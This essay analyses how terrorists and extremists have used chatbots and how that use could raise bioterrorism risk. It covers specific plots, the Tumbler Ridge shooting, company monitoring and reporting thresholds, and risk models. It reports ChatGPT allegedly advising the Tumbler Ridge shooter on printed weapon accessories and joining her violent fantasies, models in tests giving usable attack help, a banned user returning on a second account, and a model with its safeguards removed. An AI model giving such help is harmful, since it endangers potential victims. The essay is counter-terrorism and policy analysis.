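Laboratory trials use volunteers who don't want to kill anyone, so they can't show what people with intent do with a chatbot. Police files, company records and interviews with former fighters now provide some evidence. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part and excludes people who used AI only for propaganda.

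ICCT's count of eleven probably reflects what the police have chosen to disclose. Zoschak and Keneally's American list and Europol's European one together contain 119 attacks and plots for 2025. At that rate there would have been about 220 by October 2026, when ICCT published its count, and eleven would be one in twenty. Chatbots are now so common that more than one plotter in twenty must have used one for something. In one of the newest cases, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they have said only that he allegedly used AI in the potential planning.

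Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps technology companies deal with extremists, has a longer list of 30 cases identified by July 2026, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). AI had some part in preparing the attacks that killed these people, but they might have died without it.

### Three explosions

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. The Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. The sheriff called it the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only information already on the internet, along with warnings.

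On 17 May 2025, Guy Bartkus, 25, blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. According to a federal complaint, records from an AI chat application show that he asked about explosives. The complaint also alleges that another man, Daniel Park, sent him chemicals and stayed at his home for about two weeks so they could experiment together. Park died in custody that June, before any trial.

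The car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 killed far more people. Tech Against Terrorism says the group's "in-house engineer" had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device. But Indian investigators say the group still arrived at its explosives by trial and error.

AI probably didn't change the result in any of these cases. Livelsberger had military training, Bartkus allegedly had a partner and a supplier, and the Delhi group had several educated members. All three could have found similar information elsewhere, though perhaps more slowly. The Las Vegas explosion killed nobody, and the Palm Springs bomb killed only Bartkus.

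### What former Boko Haram members said

The best evidence on an organised group comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement. The interviewees came from both of its main factions, including ISWAP, an Islamic State affiliate.

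In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Juelich summarises what they told her. Since 2023 the group had used leading chatbots to work out how to use captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, think of new tactics, study failed attacks and improve its secrecy. AI also played an important part in how the group learned to arm drones. A former commander said that "trial and error can kill you", whereas AI "gives you accuracy".

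The group had units that worked with AI and trained others to use it. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former ISWAP member recalled foreign trainers gathering the top people in a room and demonstrating a chatbot with a projector. This contradicts the impression, which Wells's 2025 study also gave, that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI.

One episode does not fit well with the commander's remark about accuracy. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP asked AI how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. The AI could describe a jump, but the riders still had to learn it through practice. A group that accepts 18 training deaths can also continue after mistakes that would end a lone plotter's project.

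All this depends on what former members remembered and chose to tell. Interviewing each person about twice let Juelich go back over details, and people from rival factions described similar practices. But people who have left a violent group may exaggerate its abilities or play down their own part, and a man who says that AI made a bomb more lethal has usually not compared it with one built without AI. Juelich says she did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, but her own account is the better authority. ICCT says her research "demonstrated" how terrorist groups improve their operations with AI. The interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram used AI widely, but weaker evidence that more people died as a result.

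Some of the former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, and writes that the cases so far have not reached the catastrophic level AI companies warn about. She worries that small gains add up until they make something new possible, as with the drones. CSIS researchers also expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", though they are less worried about where it leads.

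### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

An AI company can read what its users asked, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The Yemeni case is the closest to terrorism. A cell in the north of the country was working on a guided rocket and two longer-range missile projects, and it used Claude in place of human software engineers. The members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one checking the code. They test-fired a rocket and within hours were asking Claude what had gone wrong, so the test apparently failed. The Nightly's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a reprint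 of a New York Times article, says the context makes clear that these were the Houthis. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen and have had missiles for years, so the case shows little about what private plotters can do.

Across the weapons-development cases, Anthropic found that the users already had the hardware and understood it, but lacked software or time. In Russia, a team that Anthropic believes were freelancers used Claude to program a swarm of attack drones. They tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

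Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research with possible military uses. The people involved were all working scientists, some in state programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had blocked such work on its better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, which Anthropic thinks provided little more than clerical help.

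Outsiders can check very little of this. In one of the hacking cases, Anthropic's identification of the group matches public reporting, and Microsoft had separately described the same technique. In the biology cases, Anthropic understandably doesn't name the institutions, countries or precise methods. It saw the conversations but not the workshops, and says it had limited knowledge of the Yemeni programme as a whole. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitoring works, but a company gains little by announcing that a missile programme used its product, so the basic facts are probably right.

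### Skill, ideas and encouragement

A chatbot gives a person skill when it explains how to build something. It may also change what they want to do, without making them more capable, by suggesting a target or a tactic or agreeing that the victims deserve it.

| Case | Reported help with skill | Reported help with ideas or planning | What the attackers already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Questions about explosives and ammunition | | Military training |
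| Palm Springs | Questions about explosives | | Allegedly, a partner and a supplier |
| Delhi | Research on explosives and construction | | A group with an engineer |
| Boko Haram | Weapons, bombs and drones | Tactics, secrecy and reviews of failed attacks | Years of combat, weapons and foreign trainers |
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software | | Rockets and people who understood them |
| Paris (alleged plot) | | Help with planning | Not known |

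NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that French police arrested a 27-year-old Tunisian in May 2026 over an alleged plot against a museum or a Jewish site in Paris. Investigators say he used AI to help plan it.

The people AI helped with skill all had training, equipment or partners already, and none of them resembles Amodei's disturbed loner whom a model turns into a virologist. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, thought in July 2025 that chatbots would probably matter more to lone attackers than to organised groups, and that the gains might be "incremental rather than dramatic", according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. So far he seems right about the size of the gains, but groups have used AI at least as much as individuals have.

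These cases are a skewed sample. Anthropic chose its most notable ones, and no list would include an incompetent loner who gave up when a chatbot refused to help make a weapon, or a competent one whom nobody has caught. Still, if AI were already enabling many untrained people to kill on a large scale, we would expect to have seen at least one of them carry out a large attack.

Encouragement from a chatbot is harder to trace than instructions. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, compares chatbots with "virtual planners", militants in war zones who used social media to urge people elsewhere to attack. In El Mostrador's *¿Y si Al Qaeda usa la IA para organizar ataques terroristas?* (2026), he says that lone attackers now turn to AI for some of this encouragement, though AI has not replaced human planners. This could make plots harder to detect, since an intelligence agency might have been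 watching the human planner.

AI has not made every plotter solitary, however. The same article cites two analysts at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who found Islamic State supporters discussing AI in Telegram channels and swapping questions to ask chatbots. People who want help from a chatbot may first ask other extremists how to get it, and the analysts were reading those conversations.

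### Tumbler Ridge

An AI company learned of Jesse Van Rootselaar's violent thoughts months before she killed eight people and herself, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed a teaching assistant and five children.

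OpenAI's automated review had flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. She had been describing scenarios of gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. The company closed the account but did not call the police. It later said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

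OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It defended the rule in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), arguing that unannounced police visits can distress account holders and that reporting people raises privacy concerns.

After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter, she kept using ChatGPT through a second account, which the company discovered only after the police published her name. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* describes a letter to Canada's AI minister in which OpenAI promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, prioritize the most dangerous ones, strengthen its procedures for contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian police forces. In the letter, OpenAI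 still referred to imminent and credible risk.

Whether OpenAI has kept its promises is in dispute. In September 2026 British Columbia sued the company in California for failing to warn the police. The province says in the suit that OpenAI promised reforms and never made them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. OpenAI was challenging that order at the end of October, according to paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

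A more serious allegation followed in November. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using printed weapon accessories, and joined in graphic violent fantasies, in the months before the attack. If the report is true and the conversations took place on the second account, OpenAI missed much clearer signs than the ones its staff had argued about.

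Others besides OpenAI had warnings. Police had visited the family home several times over mental health concerns. The games company Roblox banned an account of hers over a simulated shooting spree in a shopping mall, and she had posted on a website devoted to gore. A call from OpenAI in June 2025 could have led an officer to connect these warnings. But it might have led only to another visit to the house, since vague threats are common and the attack was eight months away.

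### Can the company replace the informer?

In some ways an AI company is better placed than a friend or an accomplice to notice a plot. It has the plotter's exact words, it has no loyalty to the plotter, and its software can read every conversation. In the Yemeni case, Anthropic says it found the weapons programme during development, through its own investigation, whereas outsiders have usually discovered such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

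But an AI company sees only one part of a user's life. A user's brother can tell whether he has changed, and a supplier knows what he has bought. The company may not even know who the user is. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

An undercover agent keeps talking to a plotter until he knows who the plotter is and what he has, whereas a company that finds something alarming usually refuses to help and closes the account, after which it can no longer see the user. The operator of another reseller network in Anthropic's report was back within days of a ban, and used other companies' models for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. ISD, a research group that studies extremism, recommends in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) that companies find ways to intervene beyond refusing and banning,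 and test how their models behave in long conversations that grow more extreme.

Chatbots also don't refuse reliably. In published tests, including one by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, leading models sometimes gave usable help with attacks.

### When companies report users

American companies largely decide for themselves when to report a user who seems violent. Federal law has long allowed, but not required, them to give the authorities a customer's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. They must, however, report images of child sexual abuse that they discover. Canadian privacy law also permits disclosure in an emergency. The European Union requires services that host users' content to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, although it is unclear how far this covers private conversations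 with a chatbot.

British Columbia's lawsuit could matter here. Since the 1970s, California's courts have expected psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist knows the patient and sees a few dozen people, rather than the hundreds of millions who may use an AI system.

OpenAI's requirement of imminent risk works for someone who announces that he is on his way to a school, but it works poorly for a long project. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a bomb takes days and a biological weapon months, so a person who starts asking about a biological weapon is not yet an imminent danger. If a company waits until he is, it loses the months in which the police could most easily stop him. For such weapons, the seriousness of the plan and the person's apparent progress are better grounds for a report than how soon the attack might come.

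### False alarms

A lower threshold means more reports about harmless people, because novelists, students, gamers and frightened parents all ask about violence. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. That would be eight times the rate of jihadist plots in the United States. Suppose also that the software flags 90 percent of the plotters and one in 100,000 of the other users. The later figures in the table are invented too.

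| | Plotters | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 10,000 |
| Reported, if staff pass on every serious case | 60 | 200 |
| Reported, if the danger must also look imminent | 10 | 20 |

Even with very accurate software, more than 99 percent of the flags are for people who are not planning anything. The system is usable because staff read the flags. With the lower threshold, police forces around the world would receive 260 reports, nearly a quarter of them correct, and could probably handle that many. With the higher threshold, they would receive 30 reports, a third of them correct, and would not be told about 90 plotters.

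Real figures could be much worse. If the software flagged one user in 1,000, as it might if it reacted to any violent language, staff would have a million conversations to read. Reviewers also find it hard to judge intent, even when they have plenty of time. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Working out which of the others were dangerous required specialists. Anthropic also notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, so monitoring, like informants, is likely to catch clumsy plotters first.

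Monitoring can harm people who aren't planning an attack. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a doctor, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a visit from the police, they may stop, including some who would have been better off talking. Governments could also demand reports on dissidents through a system that companies built to find killers. Human informers raise similar problems, but a chatbot company can monitor hundreds of millions of people.

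### Models that nobody watches

None of this works if the plotter runs a model on his own computer. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can download and alter them. The developers cannot see how people use the copies or take them back. In October 2026 LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reported that a self-described Nazi had removed the safeguards from one such model, given it a persona and sold access to it for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi slogans. Another altered model could run on a phone.

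Some of the people Anthropic banned had already prepared to work without Claude. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that worked offline, and a Chinese researcher developing software to suppress air defences used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Private models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones, but the bird flu researcher spent weeks using Anthropic's weakest models, which shows that people will use a less capable model if a better one refuses.

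For now, known attackers have mostly used commercial products. Former Boko Haram members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and CSIS researchers expect terrorists to keep relying on commercial models and widely available tools instead of building their own. The companies that run these models can therefore still see much of what plotters ask. They will see less as private models improve, and the plotters most likely to switch are those with the technical skill to run one and the patience to put up with its faults.

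## How much past safety rested on scarce skill

*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to the limits of technology. Its author thinks large numbers of people would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. Gwern's view is that killing is not what terrorists want most. The record fits both views equally well, because either could produce the same number of attacks. Good detection can also keep that number low, as these invented figures for a population of one billion show.

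| | Intent is rare | Skill is rare | Other barriers are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Those who also have the skill | 5 | 5 | 5,000 |
| Share of those who complete an attack each year | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Attacks per century | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks per century if everyone with intent gains the skill | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |

All three populations would suffer five attacks a century, but AI tuition would be disastrous only in the second.

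Extrapolating from past death tolls does not show how much past safety rested on scarce skill. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes one such calculation, in which attacks become about three times rarer for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extending that pattern gives a chance of about 14 in a million that any one attack kills more than five billion people. The calculation has no input for skill, so its result would be the same even if every would-be killer had expert help.

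In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past ones. They propose that one group write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened, and that insurance underwriters then estimate the odds and losses. That would make analysts consider more possibilities, but the underwriters would still have to guess how many people intend to cause such a disaster.

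### Ten years without an attack

One way to estimate willingness is to look at people who already have the skill. Suppose that 30,000 people, Esvelt's rough figure for those able to assemble an influenza virus, could have made a dangerous virus at any time in the past ten years, and that none of them attacked. Together they had 300,000 person-years in which to do so. If each had the same independent chance p of attacking in any year, the chance of seeing no attack at all is

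$$(1-p)^{300{,}000} \approx e^{-300{,}000\,p}$$

The chance of ten years without an attack falls to 5 percent when 300,000 × p is about 3, which makes p about 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were higher, that chance would be less than 5 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, under which the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n after n trials without an event.

If AI gave a billion people the same ability as the experts, and they were just as willing to attack, that limit would allow up to 10,000 attempts a year. This figure illustrates how little the record rules out and is not a forecast. The same ten years are also compatible with a rate of zero. Righetti, whose own model comes later in this section, puts the American murder rate at 5 to 8 per 100,000 people a year. The upper limit is only five to eight times lower than that, and nobody believes the wish to start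 a pandemic is nearly that common.

The limit moves a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Upper limit on the yearly rate | Attempts a year it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 able people, ten years, no attacks; AI helps a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Only 3,000 people were really able | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 people were able for 30 years | 1 in 300,000 | About 3,300 |
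| Half of all attempts would have gone unnoticed | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |
| One attack took place | About 1 in 63,000 | About 16,000 |
| AI helps only a million people | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

If Esvelt is right that nobody yet knows of a virus that would start a pandemic, the restraint of his 30,000 people in the first row is even weaker evidence, because they never had a pandemic weapon to use.

Waiting longer would not help much, because we would need about 8,000 years without an attack to establish from the experts' record alone that they plot no more often than jihadists in the United States. Their good record is therefore too short to reassure us about a billion people gaining the skill to attack, but it also gives no reason to expect thousands of attempts.

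### Sotos and the lifetime of civilizations

Other researchers have built models that combine the number of people able to carry out an attack with a guess about how willing they are. The simplest comes from the search for life in space. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) considered whether we see no sign of other civilizations because they destroy themselves once many of their members can release a deadly germ.

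His model has two inputs. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The first attempt always succeeds. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P) raised to the power Ey, and the median survival time is

$$T \approx \frac{0.7}{E \times P}$$

To estimate E, Sotos counted scientists who had published on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He had no comparable evidence for P, so he tried different values. With 10,000 able people and a P of one in ten million per person per year, the median survival time is about 700 years, and the risk of collapse reaches 1 percent after ten years. With all 180,000 frequent authors and the same P, the median falls to about 39 years.

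Since only the product of E and P matters, a tenfold error in willingness changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the number of able people. The historical record limits the product only weakly. By the rule of three, ten years without a catastrophe give a 95% upper bound on E × P of about 0.3 a year. At that rate, the median time to a catastrophe would be just 2.3 years.

In principle, E includes only those who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. But a list of published authors measures training, so using it for E leaves out materials, detection and failed attacks. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms than appear on the list. His survival estimates are therefore best read as what would happen if skill had been the only barrier and no longer was one.

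He also points out that if somebody acquires the skill in order to end civilization, that person's P is 1, and an average over ordinary scientists is irrelevant. This matters more for AI than for biology, because scientists mostly learn biology for other reasons, while someone who asks an AI tutor for help with a weapon already has the intent.

Survival estimates also depend on whether the end point is extinction or the collapse of civilization. Sotos cites an earlier model by Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million yearly chance of releasing a germ that kills half the population. Cooper found an average of 8,000 years before extinction. But those inputs imply about 1,000 releases in the first year, so civilization would presumably collapse almost at once, and only a small remnant would be alive for most of the 8,000 years.

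### Weak and powerful attackers

Sotos treats all able people alike. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare weak actors, such as amateur biologists, with powerful ones, such as governments. Each actor must pass a series of independent steps. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to close to one for the strongest. Power follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

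They found that if a biological disaster happens, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more common. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Ten powerful actors and 100,000 weak ones all try. The powerful actors pass each step 90 percent of the time, and the weak ones 30 percent.

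| Steps to a release | Successes by the 10 powerful actors | Successes by the 100,000 weak actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 73 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2,700 |
| 6, one of them very hard | 3.0 | 0.02 |

In the last row, powerful actors pass the hard step half the time and weak actors once in 10,000 attempts. That step more than cancels the weak actors' advantage in numbers. In *Who Should We Fear More*, too, the hardest step limits an actor most when the steps are unequal. Montague (2023) summarises Sandberg and Nelson as finding that weak individuals together pose most of the danger, but also notes their warning that one much harder step could overturn this conclusion. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, the conclusion holds only for short chains of steps.

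For AI, this means that whether it makes the hardest step easier matters more than how many steps it makes easier. If the hardest step is knowing what to do, an AI tutor could enable a great many weak actors. If it is getting the materials, or keeping cells alive by hand, the tutor would change much less. The model doesn't show which step is hardest, and it doesn't include how many actors want to attack.

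### What experts expect

Another approach is to ask specialists to estimate the risk directly. For its 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached several levels of ability. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and newer models have since scored about that well.

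The fivefold rise depends on the belief that such abilities translate into practical help, and most forecasters overestimated that help in Active Site's laboratory trial. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, came closer than the biosecurity experts or the virologists. That is a reason to treat the experts' 1.5 percent with some caution, though the trial tested models from mid-2025.

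Estimates of the risk depend about as much on who is asked as on what is assumed about AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) analyses a forecasting tournament whose 170 participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. The median superforecaster gave a 1.5 percent chance that an engineered germ would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. The median expert gave 8 percent, about five times as high, even after the two groups had debated the question. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimate.

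A single overall forecast also doesn't show the reasons behind it. Two people who both answer 0.3 percent may disagree completely about whether attackers lack skill or intent, and if they do, they should also disagree about how much AI changes the risk.

### From a laboratory test to a death toll

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to connect tests of AI with deaths. Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, considers one threat, an individual or very small group that makes a known virus and starts an epidemic. He multiplies six numbers: the number of people with enough money, the share who could make the virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would overcome the other obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, and the average number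 of deaths if it does.

These are his central estimates for three groups, though his tables differ slightly on some of them.

| | PhDs with laboratory training in biology | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who get past materials, detection and other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
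| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

He puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at about one in five, with 2.5 million deaths on average. His simulations estimate that there are about 89,000 able people today, a 0.15 percent chance of an epidemic each year, and 2,000 expected deaths a year. The last figure is an average over many years without an epidemic and a very rare catastrophe.

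Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make the virus within three months. In a planning exercise, it helps them write attack plans that government-appointed judges rate as satisfactory. The number of able people rises elevenfold to 981,000, the yearly risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold to 1.05 percent, and expected deaths rise to 14,000. The risk rises less than the number of able people because most of the newly able are graduates or laypeople, who he thinks are less likely to try than biologists.

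AI would have to help attackers succeed quickly to have this effect. Righetti estimates that each doubling of the time required halves the number of attackers who persist, so only about 8 percent of those willing to spend a month would spend a year. In a related survey, this persistent minority accounted for most of the chance that novices would succeed without such help. Advice that works only after a year would therefore help few people, which supports what Amodei said about impatient killers.

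The share of people who would try is the weakest input. Righetti found about two cases in 30 years in which a science graduate might have chosen an epidemic weapon if one had been available, which suggests one attempt a year per 100 million graduates. A comparison with plots to kill American presidents gave him a rate about ten times higher, and some forecasters gave answers as high as 100 per million. He chose a rate between the first two for graduates and ten times that rate for biologists, partly because biologists know the option exists and are more likely to succeed. Amodei, by contrast, expects people with more training to be less willing to kill.

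Expected deaths in the model depend on both skill and willingness. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year, because few of the people who gained the skill wanted to use it. Raising only their willingness, to one per million, left expected deaths below 33,000. With both changes, they passed 100,000. So AI could do much more harm if it also made such an attack seem worth trying, for instance after a widely reported success.

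Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. His 90 percent range for the yearly risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent today and from 0.15 to nearly 13 percent with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave median risks of 0.1 percent without AI and 0.6 percent with it. Their agreement is weaker evidence because they had read his estimates first and some of their ranges did not overlap.

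### If skill were no longer scarce

Righetti's central estimates also let us roughly estimate how much scarce skill protects against this one threat. Multiplying them, without his simulations, gives about 0.16 epidemics a century today, close to his own result. The table shows the effect of changing one barrier at a time.

| | Expected epidemics per century |
|---|---|
| Today | 0.16 |
| AI raises laboratory success as in Righetti's scenario, with no change in willingness | 0.7 |
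| The same, and graduates and laypeople become twice as willing to try | 1.1 |
| Everyone with the money has the skill, and nothing else changes | 14 |
| Everyone has the skill, but a tenth as many get past the other obstacles | 1.4 |
| Everyone has the skill, but a hundredth as many get past the other obstacles | 0.14 |

On these numbers, the scarcity of skill now prevents about 99 of every 100 epidemics that lone attackers would otherwise cause. If skill were no longer scarce but materials, detection and willingness stayed the same, the risk would grow about 90-fold. Righetti's scenario removes only a small part of that protection, since 89 percent of science graduates and 99 percent of laypeople would still be unable to make the virus.

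The factor of 90 depends on his assumption that biologists are the most willing to attack. If everyone had the laypeople's rate of one attempt a year per 100 million people, removing the skill barrier would result in about 11 epidemics a century, close to the 14 under his assumption. But today's figure would drop to 0.02, so scarce skill would be reducing the risk by a factor of nearly 600. As in the earlier example of correlation between ability and motive, the assumption matters much more for explaining past safety than for predicting the risk without a skill barrier.

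The final figure of 14 epidemics a century depends on the guesses about ordinary people. Ordinary people account for about three quarters of those epidemics, and if their willingness were ten times higher, the total would be more than 100. The figure may also be too high, because Righetti's 26 percent for getting past the other obstacles applies to people who could succeed in a laboratory unaided. Novices who relied on AI for their skill would probably do worse. In the related survey, the median expert thought that only about 10 percent of science graduates could obtain the necessary DNA, even without mandatory screening of orders.

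The last two rows show how much the remaining barriers could reduce the risk. If a hundredth as many people got past them, roughly the effect Esvelt claims for universal DNA screening, the risk would be no higher than today even without a skill barrier. But screening still has gaps, and an AI that can teach laboratory work might also help people find them.
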